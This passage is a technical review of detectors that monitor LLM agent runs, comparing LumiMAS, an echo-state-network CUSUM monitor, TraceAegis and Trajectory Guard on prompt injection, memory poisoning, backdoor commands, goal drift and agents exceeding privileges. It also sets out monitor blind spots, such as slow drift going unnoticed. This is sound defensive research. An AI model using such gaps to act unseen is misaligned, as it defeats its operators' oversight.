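The tests cover five kinds of failure. Two of them, hallucination (a model making things up) and bias, arose without any attack, in two applications designed so that these failures could be found by checking outputs against an answer key. The other three are attacks. In direct prompt injection, a user's request contains malicious instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in outside material that the agent reads, such as a web page. Memory poisoning puts false information into a database that the agents consult.

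For comparison, Solomon and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, giving it each agent's input and output and a description of the possible failures. They also tested an agent version that could search the web. Neither judge received examples of the application's ordinary runs or had a threshold tuned on known failures, so LumiMAS had an advantage. The table gives recall, then the false-alarm rate, for applications built with CrewAI running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The figures for direct injection are averages over three attacks.

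| Failure | Application | LumiMAS, combined | GPT-4o judge | Agent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Question answering | 63%, 10% | 25%, 6% | 28%, 9% |
| Bias | Multiple-choice questions | 69%, 37% | 93%, 12% | 90%, 10% |
| Direct injection | Trip planner | 80%, 27% | 91%, 70% | 87%, 46% |
| Indirect injection | Instagram post writer | 97%, 3% | 93%, 81% | 92%, 62% |
| Memory poisoning | Real-estate reports | 64%, 64% | 89%, 28% | 80%, 24% |

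LumiMAS did much better than the judges on indirect injection, mainly because it raised far fewer false alarms. It did worse on bias, and it did no better than guessing on memory poisoning because it flagged the same share of poisoned and ordinary runs. Its false-alarm rate averaged 28% over the seven scenarios, counting the three direct injections separately.

Each kind of failure in the table occurs in only one application, so the results cannot show that indirect injection is easy to detect in general. The Instagram application may simply be very regular. Tests with LangGraph suggest that the application matters a lot. When users injected misinformation, the combined detector classified 99% of runs correctly in a story-writing application but only 68% in a trip planner. The GPT-4o judge scored 87% on the story-writing application and 95% on the trip planner, so the better method depended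 on the application. The judge also beat the combined detector on the other two attacks on the trip planner.

LumiMAS had a precision of 97% on indirect injection, in a test where half the runs were failures. If 2% of runs were attacks, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 40%. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect on their own detector, which had a respectable AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of only 7.6% at a 2% attack rate. LumiMAS's 3% false-alarm rate comes from three alarms in 100 ordinary runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 8.5%.

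LumiMAS took an average of 0.07 seconds to score a run and used no model tokens, while the GPT-4o judge took 10.6 seconds and about 4,100 tokens. The published token counts for the agent judge, 1.3 million to 9.9 million per run, seem likely to contain a counting error, because each judgement took only 12 to 30 seconds. Solomon and colleagues describe LumiMAS as working in real time, but in these tests it scored complete logs, so it could not have stopped an agent from sending an email during the run.

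### What each kind of feature adds

Solomon and colleagues also tested the operational and semantic autoencoders separately. The table shows the share of runs each detector classified correctly. Guessing would get 50% right.

| Failure | Operational only | Semantic only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 74.5% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Bias | 62.5% | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| Direct injection: misinformation | 79.5% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
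| Direct injection: exhaustion | 80.5% | 80.0% | 86.5% |
| Direct injection: backdoor | 62.5% | 69.5% | 62.0% |
| Indirect injection | 96.5% | 89.0% | 97.0% |
| Memory poisoning | 54.0% | 69.0% | 50.0% |
| Average | 72.9% | 74.4% | 74.2% |

Adding operational features to semantic ones did not raise average accuracy. It lowered the false-alarm rate from 32% to 28%, but recall fell from 80% to 76%. Operational features helped most with exhaustion attacks, which make agents waste time and tokens, and with indirect injection. Semantic features helped most with memory poisoning, where agents go through their usual steps with false information.

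Operational features made the combined detector worse on memory poisoning and on the backdoor attack, in which the user's request contains a hidden command. This may be partly due to how LumiMAS joins the two kinds of features. The 2026 version of the paper also tests early fusion, which joins them at the start instead of after compression. Early fusion raised accuracy on memory poisoning from 48% to 72%. It also did better on both kinds of injection, but worse on bias and on hallucination, where accuracy fell from 77% to 68%. Average accuracy over the five kinds of failure was 77% with early fusion and 73% with the original method.

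How useful a feature is also depends on the model the agents run on. When the bias application ran on o3-mini, another small OpenAI model, the operational detector's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 80.5%, while the semantic detector's stayed near 60%. So there is no firm basis for a rule such as "use operational features for attacks and semantic ones for bias".

The paper also tests LogBERT, a detector designed for ordinary software logs, which shows how much can be detected from the order of log entries alone. LogBERT learns to fill in hidden entries from the entries around them, so it has little evidence to use when an agent misbehaves without changing the usual order. With agents running on o3-mini, it caught every exhaustion attack, at a false-alarm rate of 32%, because that attack disturbs the sequence of events. It caught only 54% of backdoor attacks at the same false-alarm rate, and in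 the hallucination test it flagged every run, ordinary or not. On the LangGraph applications its accuracy was between 46% and 51%, about the same as guessing.

Even LumiMAS's best results provide little evidence of how well it detects harmful actions, because most of the failures it was tested on are wrong or manipulated text, such as a biased answer or a travel plan containing false information. The backdoor attack is the closest to an agent secretly following someone else's orders, and the combined detector caught only 51% of the runs with this attack on GPT-4o mini.

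### Classifying and explaining an alarm

LumiMAS sends each flagged log to a classification agent, a language model whose prompt describes five kinds of failure and normal operation. The agent must choose one of these six labels. If it chooses "benign", LumiMAS drops the alarm. Otherwise, a second agent reads the log in order, identifies which of the application's agents introduced the problem, and explains how it spread.

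The classification agent lowered the combined detector's average false-alarm rate from 28% to 10%. Recall fell from 76% to 68%, because the agent also dismissed some real failures. At the imaginary company, where 10 of 10,000 daily runs are unsafe, these rates would produce about 1,000 false alarms and seven correct ones a day.

Adding the classification agent also removes most of LumiMAS's advantage in speed and cost. With it, LumiMAS averaged about 10 seconds and 27,000 tokens per run in the tests. The GPT-4o judge took about the same time and used less than a sixth of the tokens. The gap would be smaller in normal operation, because fewer runs would fail and LumiMAS would call the classification agent less often.

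The classification agent often mistook attacks for hallucinations, which could send an investigator looking for a weak model instead of an attacker. The second agent was better than the judges at identifying which agent was responsible for an attack, but slightly worse for hallucination and bias. Three experts gave the explanations an average of 7.3 out of 10, close to the 7.5 from an automatic scoring method. But the automatic method rated explanations of direct injection highest and those of bias lowest, while the experts did the reverse, so the automatic scores are a poor guide to which explanations an operator should trust.

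### When the application changes

Solomon and colleagues made two harmless changes to the CrewAI trip planner and scored its runs with the old detector. In the first, they reworded one agent's description without changing its meaning. In the second, they gave the agents a new tool for checking the weather.

| Application | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95% | 25% | 85% |
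| One description reworded | 90% | 27% | 81.5% |
| Weather tool added | 100% | 89% | 55.5% |

The new wording made little difference, but after the tool was added, LumiMAS flagged 89% of ordinary runs, so its perfect recall means little.

One extra tool can change many features at once. The number of different tools rises, and each weather check adds at least one step and lengthens the run. Frameworks also commonly list the available tools in the model's prompt, so token counts can rise even in runs where no agent checks the weather. Suppose an agent's prompts average 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 40, and the weather tool's description adds 120 tokens. An average prompt would then be three standard deviations above the old mean. The autoencoder has learned only how the old application behaved, so it can't distinguish the effects of a new tool from those of a fault.

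The experiment covers one application and one added tool, so 89% is not a general estimate. Replacing a tool might do less damage if the new tool took similar time and returned similar results. Abbasi and colleagues found related problems in a wider test of detectors trained on labelled hijacked and normal runs. The detectors that had ranked best fell behind the others once about half the tool calls used tools absent from training. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely prevented this, because the detectors learned to handle unknown tools. LumiMAS would need a different remedy, since its operational features are counts and durations, not tool names.

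Changing the language model can have a similar effect even if the tools stay the same. In LumiMAS's tests, o3-mini produced shorter logs than GPT-4o mini for the same applications, and Solomon and colleagues trained separate detectors for the two models. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) ran five models through the same puzzles, and the models failed at different points. DeepSeek-R1 never chose the wrong puzzle to solve next, while GPT-5.4 did so about a third of the time. But when agents had to pick out a clue among distractions, DeepSeek-R1 failed more than half the time and GPT-5.4 less than 2% of the time. Changing the model can therefore alter both ordinary runs and the failures that a detector needs to catch.

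A provider may also update a model without the operator changing anything. One of LumiMAS's features counts the different model versions used, but the count stays at one if every call switches to the new version.

### The cost of retraining

Solomon and colleagues recommend retraining after changes that introduce new behaviour. Training all three autoencoders for the trip planner takes about five minutes on a GPU or 68 minutes on a CPU. They do not report results for a detector retrained with the weather tool, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop in performance retraining would reverse.

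Collecting new runs will usually take longer than training. If the changed application also needs 2,000 ordinary runs, a company with 10,000 runs a day can collect them in about five hours, but a team with 50 runs a day would need 40 days. Somebody must also check that the new runs are ordinary and find or create new failures to set the threshold. A detector that updates itself from recent runs, as some commercial services do, avoids the wait but may learn to treat an unnoticed attack as normal.

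Until the new detector is ready, the operator has to choose between many false alarms and no useful monitoring. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that when the model version changes, the operator should suspend the agent at once, discard the old baseline and restore service only after building a new one. This avoids relying on an outdated detector, but a suspended agent produces no customer runs for training a new one. The operator would have to generate the runs in testing, and would still need to check that a detector trained on them works on real customers' requests.

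## A monitor that scores each step of an agent's run

A monitor that scores every step can raise an alarm during the run, unlike LumiMAS, which scored complete logs. Sunny Dubey built and tested one in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. His monitor learns only from ordinary runs, usually adds less than a millisecond to a step, and needs no second language model. Its main weakness is that it works best when a run continues for several steps after a fault, and many runs end sooner.

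### What the monitor records at each step

Almost all of the monitor's input is action-log data, though Dubey calls it telemetry. Apart from timings, it includes no measurements of the machines the agent uses.

The first version turns each step into 43 numbers. Thirty-two represent the text the agent wrote, and four summarise token surprisal, the negative log of the probability the model gave each token it produced. Surprisal is high when the model spreads probability across many possible tokens. The other seven numbers cover the type of action, the latency, the length of the output and any error.

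A simple formula produces the 32 text numbers without a language model, so the operator has no extra model to download or update. The formula cuts the text into overlapping three-character pieces, so that "refund" becomes "ref", "efu", "fun" and "und", and assigns each piece to one of the 32 positions. Texts with similar spelling get similar numbers, but the formula doesn't capture meaning. "Refund paid" and "money returned" share no pieces, whereas LumiMAS's sentence transformer would probably give them similar numbers.

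| Version | Numbers per step | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | Text, token surprisal, action, latency, output length and errors |
| 2 | 43 | Tool results join the agent's text before the formula is applied |
| 3 | 51 | Eight measures of behaviour, including drift in the text, similarity to the original task, tool success and retries |
| 4 | 60 | Nine checks on content, including whether a result fits the query, has valid JSON formatting or contains odd characters |

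Version 2 matters because a tool can return garbage without the agent's own text changing much. Version 4 looks for such garbage directly.

### How an echo state network works

Like DeepLog and LLM-MAD, the monitor predicts what comes next and measures how wrong the prediction was. It predicts with an echo state network, a kind of recurrent neural network that needs little compute.

A recurrent network, such as DeepLog's LSTM, stores its memory as a list of numbers called its state. Training normally adjusts all the network's connections a little at a time, over many passes through the data. An echo state network has fixed, random recurrent connections, and training fits only the readout, the last layer, which converts the state into a prediction.

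Random connections mix recent inputs in many ways, and the readout can be trained to use the helpful mixtures. Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, describes the state as an "echo" of the inputs so far. In a small example, he randomly connected 100 units, using about 5% of the possible connections, and fed in a sine wave. Each unit produced its own distorted version of the wave. The task was to combine these responses into a different curve, half the seventh power of the sine. He ran the network for 300 steps, discarded the first 100 so that the starting state no longer mattered, and used linear regression on the rest to find a weight for each unit. The mean squared error on new data was about $4 \times 10^{-15}$.

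The network in Dubey's monitor updates its state at each step $t$ as follows:

$$h_t = (1-\alpha)\,h_{t-1} + \alpha \tanh(W h_{t-1} + W_{\text{in}} x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of measurements for the step, $h_t$ is the state, and $W$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ hold the fixed random connections. The function $\tanh$ keeps each value between −1 and 1. The leaking rate $\alpha$ controls the memory. According to *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025), a low rate preserves more of the past, while a high rate makes the network respond more to recent inputs. The readout then predicts the next step's measurements:

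$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = A\,[\,h_t;\, x_t;\, 1\,]$$

The matrix $A$ is the only part that training changes. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, finds it in a single calculation:

$$A^\top = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Each row of $X$ holds the state and measurements at one step of an ordinary run, and the matching row of $Y$ holds the measurements at the next step. $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Fitting takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a GRU, a recurrent network trained in the usual way.

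### From prediction error to alarm

The monitor treats text, surprisal and actions as separate channels. Each channel has several echo state networks with different random connections. For each network, the monitor divides every measurement's prediction error by the usual size of that error on ordinary runs that were not used for fitting. It keeps only the largest result, ignoring the sign, then squares it and averages over the $K$ networks:

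$$q_t^{(c)} = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 + \dots + r_K^2}{K}$$

where $c$ is the channel and $r_k$ is the largest result from network $k$ at step $t$.

One badly predicted step may be chance, but several in a row are more suspicious. The monitor therefore adds up the evidence with CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method that dates from 1954:

$$S_t^{(c)} = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1}^{(c)} + z(q_t^{(c)}) - \kappa\right)$$

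where $z$ puts the error on a standard scale and $\kappa$ is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at every step. In an ordinary run the error mostly stays below the allowance, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After a fault, it grows.

Suppose the allowance is 1 and the alarm threshold is 6. A fault that raises the standardised error to 3 adds 2 to the sum at each step, and the sum passes the threshold at the fourth step. A milder fault that raises the error to 1.5 adds only 0.5, so the alarm comes at the thirteenth step. If the run ends before then, the monitor misses the fault.

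A step's anomaly score is the highest of the three sums. Averaging the channels instead could hide a disturbance in the four surprisal numbers among dozens of normal values. Dubey set the threshold so that 95% of held-out ordinary runs stayed below it from start to finish, so the target false-alarm rate of 5% is per run, not per step.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection, a trade-off that *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also describes for CUSUM. Delays are therefore comparable only between detectors with the same false-alarm rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares detectors at the same false-alarm rate on models that start inventing facts in the middle of a text. A CUSUM detector responded 11 to 13 tokens after the invention began, while a baseline that scored tokens one by one took 31. But the CUSUM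 figure covers only the inventions that the detector caught. A detector can appear fast because it misses the slow cases, so its delay is hard to interpret without its detection rate.

### The test runs and their injected faults

Dubey collected 2,823 agent runs in 25 datasets. The agents used LangGraph, AutoGen or custom software, and ran on three small open models (two versions of Qwen 2.5 and one of Llama 3.1) or on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper describes all 2,823 runs as live agents using real tools in one passage, but gives the number with real tools as 770 in another. Its list of limitations also mentions mock tools, so 770 is probably the safer estimate of how many runs were realistic.

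In many of the runs, Dubey injected a fault at a known step and verified when it took effect. The table shows how often the monitor detected each kind of fault across nine datasets before version 4 added the content checks.

| Injected fault | What happens | Detected | Relation to unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | The agent repeats its steps | 48–100% | A malfunction that wastes time and money |
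| Tool cascade | Tool errors pile up | 17–100% | A malfunction |
| Goal drift | The agent turns to another task | 66–86% on four of five datasets | Similar to an agent following an outsider's orders |
| Wrong document | A search returns unrelated text | 0–20% | A malfunction that may mislead the agent |
| Malformed JSON | A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% | A malfunction |

Only goal drift closely resembles unsafe behaviour, and the monitor's success in detecting it depends on the change being abrupt. Every monitor based on prediction error missed slow drift, because each step looked much like the one before. An agent that gradually exceeds its instructions could escape detection in the same way. Corrupted documents are like indirect prompt injection in that both reach the agent through a tool, but unrelated or garbled text contains no instructions for the agent.

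A language-model judge may be better than the monitor at detecting goal drift. In one dataset, a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge detected all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted content, all of which the monitor detected.

The content checks in version 4 raised detection of content faults from 27% to 58% over ten datasets, and detection of other faults from 74% to 79%. Here the content checks had their own alarm threshold, which may have allowed more false alarms in total. When all the checks shared a single limit on false alarms, detection of content faults rose only to 45%, and detection of other faults fell slightly.

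### Detection depends on how long the run continues

The main comparison is with a memoryless monitor, which computes the Mahalanobis distance between the current step and the average ordinary step. It uses about a fiftieth as much compute. It can raise an alarm at the first strange step, but it cannot combine weak evidence from several steps.

Of 1,002 runs with injected faults, the echo state monitor detected the fault in 645 (64%) and the memoryless one in 429 (43%). In 300 runs, neither detected it. The echo state monitor's advantage was much larger in runs that continued longer after the fault.

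| Steps after the fault | Lead of the echo state monitor in detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 points |
| 9 or more | 40 points |

These 1,002 runs may include some from a simulator, because the same part of the study includes both simulated and real results. But the pattern also appears in runs from live models. The monitor detected 57% of faults in a set of long Qwen runs and 38% in a matching set of Gemini runs. The Gemini runs had a median of four steps left after the fault, compared with eight for the Qwen runs. When Dubey compared runs with similar numbers of steps left, the rates were 56% and 53%.

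The memoryless monitor did better on two sets of short research tasks, with an AUROC of 0.848 against 0.777 on one and 0.665 against 0.556 on the other. CUSUM has little time to build up evidence in a short run. These datasets also had the fewest ordinary runs, and a recurrent network probably needs more of them than a simple average does.

Dubey also combined the two monitors, using labelled failures to set their weights. The combination had the best average AUROC (0.826, against 0.802 and 0.807), but on each of eight datasets it detected fewer faults than the better single monitor, by 14 points on average. An operator should therefore use the combination only when the usual length of the agent's runs is unknown, and otherwise choose one monitor.

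In simulation, the echo state monitor detected 71% of failures with 4.4% false alarms and had an AUROC of 0.872. But Dubey wrote the simulated measurements directly and built a signature for each fault into them, so the test shows only that the monitor can find those signatures. The comparison with a GRU in the same simulator is more useful. The GRU did better than the echo state network once it had the same separate channels and CUSUM sums, so most of the benefit comes from accumulating evidence channel by channel. The echo state network is mainly a way to make the predictions with little compute.

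### Why token surprisal made no difference

When Dubey removed token surprisal from four datasets that included it, AUROC changed by 0.000 and the detection rate by 0.002. The alarm's design helps explain this, because the monitor uses only the highest of its three sums, so the surprisal channel matters only when it reaches the threshold before the others. Looping, tool errors and sudden changes of task all disturb the actions or the text, and a model can repeat a failed call with very low token surprisal.

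The result makes the monitor easier to deploy, because an operator can use it with a provider that does not supply token probabilities. But the monitor needs the tool results, which OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out. The result applies only to injected faults, so surprisal may still help detect a model that makes up an answer.

The monitor takes about 0.2 milliseconds to score a step and a median of 0.67 milliseconds to prepare the measurements, though preparation takes more than one millisecond in the slowest 5% of steps. This adds less than 20 milliseconds to a 20-step run, which is negligible compared with the seconds an agent spends waiting for its model.

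Changing the agent's model degrades the monitor's performance more. After calibration on Qwen, the monitor flagged 75% of ordinary Llama runs and ranked failures no better than chance. When Dubey recalibrated it on ordinary Llama runs, AUROC rose to 0.885. Recalibration takes seconds, but the operator must first collect the runs, as with LumiMAS.

### Other people's benchmarks and natural failures

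Dubey also tested the monitor on two benchmarks from other researchers. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected about 2,300 runs of agents working on mathematics, programming and general tasks. Each failed run is labelled at its decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Zhang and colleagues created some errors deliberately and had several language models locate the others. They call a run "safe" if it succeeded without such an error, so their benchmark measures competence rather than harm.

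The monitor's AUROC on these runs was 0.745, but with a threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would. Much of the poor result is due to runs ending soon after the error. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the error, and neither monitor detected any of these. Only 7% continued for nine or more steps after it, and among those the echo state monitor detected 51% and the memoryless one 17%.

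*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test of safety, with 503 safe runs and 497 unsafe runs involving harms such as leaked private data and financial loss. On the 604 runs with at least four steps, the echo state monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and detected 31% of the unsafe ones. Δ-Mahalanobis, a variant of the memoryless monitor, did slightly worse than guessing.

The monitor detected 51% of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it should have, and 47% of those in which it relied on unchecked tool output. It detected only 4% of the runs in which the agent gave inaccurate information. These results are some of the better evidence that a detector with no rules about safety can catch unsafe actions, although it missed about half of the runs even for the kinds it detected best. Language models generated the benchmark's runs, including the tool results, and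 real agents may leave weaker or different signs.

For comparison, GPT-5.4, used as a judge, detected 87% of the unsafe runs in the full benchmark. The precision Li and colleagues report implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. At a company with few unsafe runs, that rate would produce far too many false alarms. A monitor that takes little compute and has a low false-alarm rate could complement a judge that catches more, but only if the monitor does not filter out cases the judge would have caught.

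Failures that arose without injection were harder to detect. Of 30 runs with a setting that makes the model's output more random, 11 failed. Seven agents stopped without giving an answer, three made up figures and one mixed unsupported material into its answer. The monitor caught one of the three runs with made-up figures, and its ranking of the 11 failures overall was worse than chance. Even after calibration on runs with the same setting, it flagged 36% of ordinary runs. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that a monitor that detects injected faults may not detect failures that arise on their own.

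A five-line check for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven silent stops with no false alarms. Dubey acknowledges that the monitor cannot detect a wrong but well-formed number without an outside source to compare it with. The same problem arises with the misdirected kettle reply, because the other customer's address is also valid.

### Repair after an alarm

Dubey's main repair result, a 45% recovery rate, came from fixed checks rather than the echo state monitor's alarms. The tasks required the agent to calculate a total from tool results. One check recalculates the total, and the other confirms that the agent made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 correct runs. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised 11 false alarms. On 120 new runs, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. The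 checks do better because they test the answer itself, but someone has to write them for each kind of task.

When a check failed, Dubey returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and had it continue from there. The table gives averages over three attempts at 55 wrong runs.

| What the agent received on returning | Runs corrected |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| The name of the failed check, without any values | 45% |
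| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The finding, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use its calculator | 28% |
| An adaptive choice of response | 21% |

A second attempt alone corrected 16% of runs, so only the improvement beyond that is due to the messages. After correction for the five comparisons, only naming the failed check had a statistically reliable advantage. Supplying values did not help more, even though 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and did not make any correct run incorrect.

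Retries after the monitor's own alarms were much less successful. In a test of 25 runs with five kinds of fault, a retry fixed four of the five cases of goal drift and none of the others. If a tool is broken, going back a few steps leads the agent to the same tool again. Stopping the run still saved money, because looping agents stopped after 10 steps instead of 30.

Returning to an earlier step is enough when an agent only gathers facts, but it does not undo changes the agent has made elsewhere. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both the conversation and the files or services under its control. The agent chooses when to go back and writes itself a note about what failed. This suits an agent that realises it has made a mistake, but an agent acting on a hidden instruction may see no reason to go back. *AgentTether* (2026) starts repair only after a whole run has failed.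 It then diagnoses the failure and adds guidance to the next attempt. By then, a payment from the first attempt may have gone through.

Dubey's monitor can raise an alarm earlier, but it scores a step only after the tool has returned, because its measurements include the result, the latency and any error. It could therefore stop an agent partway through exporting customer records one at a time, but not one that exported the whole table in a single call. To prevent that, the operator would need to check the proposed call and its arguments before the tool runs.

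## TraceAegis and Trajectory Guard: learning the usual order of tool calls

To check a call before it runs, an operator needs to know which calls the agent normally makes at that point and with what arguments. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) extracts this knowledge from past runs as rules that a person can read. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a neural network to learn it. Both check a whole sequence of calls, while Agent-Sentry checks each proposed action before it happens. One objection to all three is that a capable agent will sometimes find a legitimate route it has never taken before.

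### How TraceAegis turns past runs into rules

TraceAegis uses only gateway logs, not system telemetry. These logs record the name, input, output and position of each tool call. Liu and colleagues chose them because companies often cannot access an agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of accepted symptom keywords, sends the matching ones to a tool that recommends departments, and then fetches a visit checklist from each recommended department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch the two checklists in either order. The hospital has 18 departments, so a detector that memorised whole runs would need to have seen all 306 ordered pairs of departments to cover visits to two of them.

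TraceAegis avoids this by giving each tool a level, starting with the earliest position at which the tool appears in any past run. Suppose the history holds two runs:

- keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics → psychiatry
- keywords → recommendation → psychiatry → orthopaedics

The keyword tool gets level 1 and the recommendation tool level 2. Orthopaedics comes third in one run and psychiatry third in the other, so both get level 3. When past runs are less regular, the algorithm adjusts the levels until every call in every past run is on the same level as the call before it or one level deeper.

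TraceAegis treats tools on the same level as interchangeable, so it splits each run into what Liu and colleagues call execution units, each with one tool per level. Both runs above split into the same two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry. Eighteen units cover every combination of departments.

A language model then reads each unit, names the behaviour (such as a visit to orthopaedics) and writes a condition for each call. One past run might give the rule that knee pain leads to orthopaedics, and another that arm pain does. The model merges rules from units with the same sequence of calls, so the final rule accepts either symptom. When merging, it is instructed to keep the conditions found in most runs and drop outliers. This makes the rules simpler, but it could also discard a rare, genuine symptom, and the next patient with that symptom might trigger a false alarm.

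### Checking a new run for order, then for content

Suppose a patient reports back pain and the agent fetches the keywords, gets a recommendation and retrieves the psychiatry checklist. TraceAegis splits the run into units and checks whether each has occurred before. These calls form a unit that has occurred before, so the run passes. If the agent had fetched the checklist before the keywords, TraceAegis would have raised an alarm without checking the content.

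A language model then compares the run's conditions with the rule for psychiatry, call by call. The rule covers symptoms such as psychological discomfort, and back pain resembles none of them, so TraceAegis raises an alarm. The comparison is lenient because it accepts similar terms, such as "chest pain" for "chest discomfort", and needs only one similar item per call, ignoring any extra items. A run for a patient with both back pain and psychological discomfort would therefore pass, even if the agent sent the patient only to psychiatry.

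Each condition in the rules applies to a single call, so the rules have no obvious way to express a relation between calls. In the kettle example, the address in the reply should belong to the customer whose order the agent looked up. TraceAegis would probably miss a reply to the wrong customer, because the calls come in the usual sequence and any customer's address is plausible. An omission that leaves the order of calls unchanged would also pass the order check.

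TraceAegis needs no attack examples and has no numerical threshold to tune. It does need a clean history, because new runs can add relations between tools but never remove them. Under the published algorithm, a single past run that began with the orthopaedics checklist would move that tool to level 1, and every tool that had come before it would move up as well. In the two-run example, all four tools would end up on level 1, and the order check would accept them in any order.

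### TraceAegis on its benchmark and on a company's logs

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from the hospital agent and a procurement agent for a car manufacturer. The procurement agent finds the division responsible for an item, checks the size of the budget and submits the request through the right channel. For each agent, the benchmark has 1,300 normal runs and two classes of 150 anomalies:

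- **New sequences:** a user has the agent search for sensitive files, for example, or a tool's result contains a hidden instruction.
- **Familiar sequences with the wrong content:** the agent sends a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, to the equipment division.

The table compares TraceAegis with the same language model used alone as a judge. The false-alarm rates were calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which are consistent with a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs.

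| Language model | Agent | Judge alone: recall, false alarms | TraceAegis: recall, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Hospital | 78%, 2% | 97%, 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Procurement | 49%, 2% | 93%, 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Hospital | 78%, 5% | 96%, 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Procurement | 76%, 4% | 93%, 7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Hospital | 76%, 52% | 93%, 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Procurement | 35%, 1% | 71%, 22% |

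TraceAegis's rules raised recall in every case, but they usually caused more false alarms too. They helped most with procurement runs that had a familiar sequence but the wrong content. GPT-OSS caught 13 of these 150 runs alone and 130 with the rules, probably because a general model lacks information about which division of a company buys what. The smaller Gemma model raised so many false alarms that TraceAegis would be hard to use with it.

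Splitting runs into units matters a great deal. Without it, the GPT-OSS version flagged about 74% of normal hospital runs instead of 8%.

The wrong-content anomalies may be easier to spot than a single wrong value in an otherwise normal run. In the hospital data they average 6.6 calls, compared with 4.7 for normal runs, so they differ in length as well as content.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in code. The agent works in five fixed stages: it gathers context, prepares the data, analyses the code, verifies the result by running it and writes a report. Testers hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent read during the analysis. Some attacks made the agent write the report before verifying the result. Others replaced a link to code with a script that opened an outside connection.

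TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such altered runs (94%). It also found 14 openly malicious instructions among 1,087 tool responses. A fixed five-stage workflow is close to the best case for a detector that learns order. Liu and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for the company's normal runs.

### Why standard detectors failed on agent plans

Advani began with a simpler method that uses a ready-made embedding model to turn each step into a list of numbers, averages the lists over the run, and scores the average with a standard anomaly detector. The table shows how such detectors did on 1,000 good runs and 836 runs with artificial anomalies. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around normal examples, and a variational autoencoder compresses each input to a probability distribution.

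| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 43% | 70% | 0.53 |
| One-class SVM | 45% | 71% | 0.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | 86% | 57% | 0.69 |
| Trajectory Guard | 94% | 91% | 0.92 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 93% | 98% | 0.95 |

The isolation forest and the one-class SVM did worse than flagging every run, which would give a precision of 46% and an F1 of 0.63.

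Advani's explanation is that averaging dilutes the odd step. If a run has $n$ ordinary steps with average $\bar{v}$, adding a strange step $u$ moves the average by

$$\frac{u-\bar{v}}{n+1}$$

If a run has nine ordinary steps and one strange one, the average moves only a tenth of the way towards the strange step. Runs for different tasks may easily differ by more than that, which hides the strange step. The average also doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so it cannot be used to detect that an agent did things in the wrong order.

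### How Trajectory Guard combines the task and the steps

Trajectory Guard is a Siamese recurrent autoencoder. It has two networks whose outputs can be compared. One converts the task description into 128 numbers, $v_t$. The other, a GRU, reads the steps in order and compresses them into another 128 numbers, $v_s$. A decoder then tries to rebuild the steps from $v_s$.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

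$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The contrastive part teaches the networks which steps suit which task:

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = \max\left(0,\; d(v_t, v_s) - d(v_t, v_s') + 1\right)$$

where $d$ is distance and $v_s'$ comes from a run for a different task. This part is zero once the right run is closer to the task than the wrong run by at least 1. For the kettle question, training would pull the order lookup closer and push away, say, a run that upgrades a phone contract. Each batch holds 16 tasks with their runs, so the other 15 runs serve as mismatches and training needs no anomalies.

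The reconstruction part is the mean squared error between the original steps and the rebuilt ones. The network uses it to learn which steps usually occur together and in what order. On validation data, using both parts gave an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the contrastive part alone and 0.75 for the reconstruction part alone.

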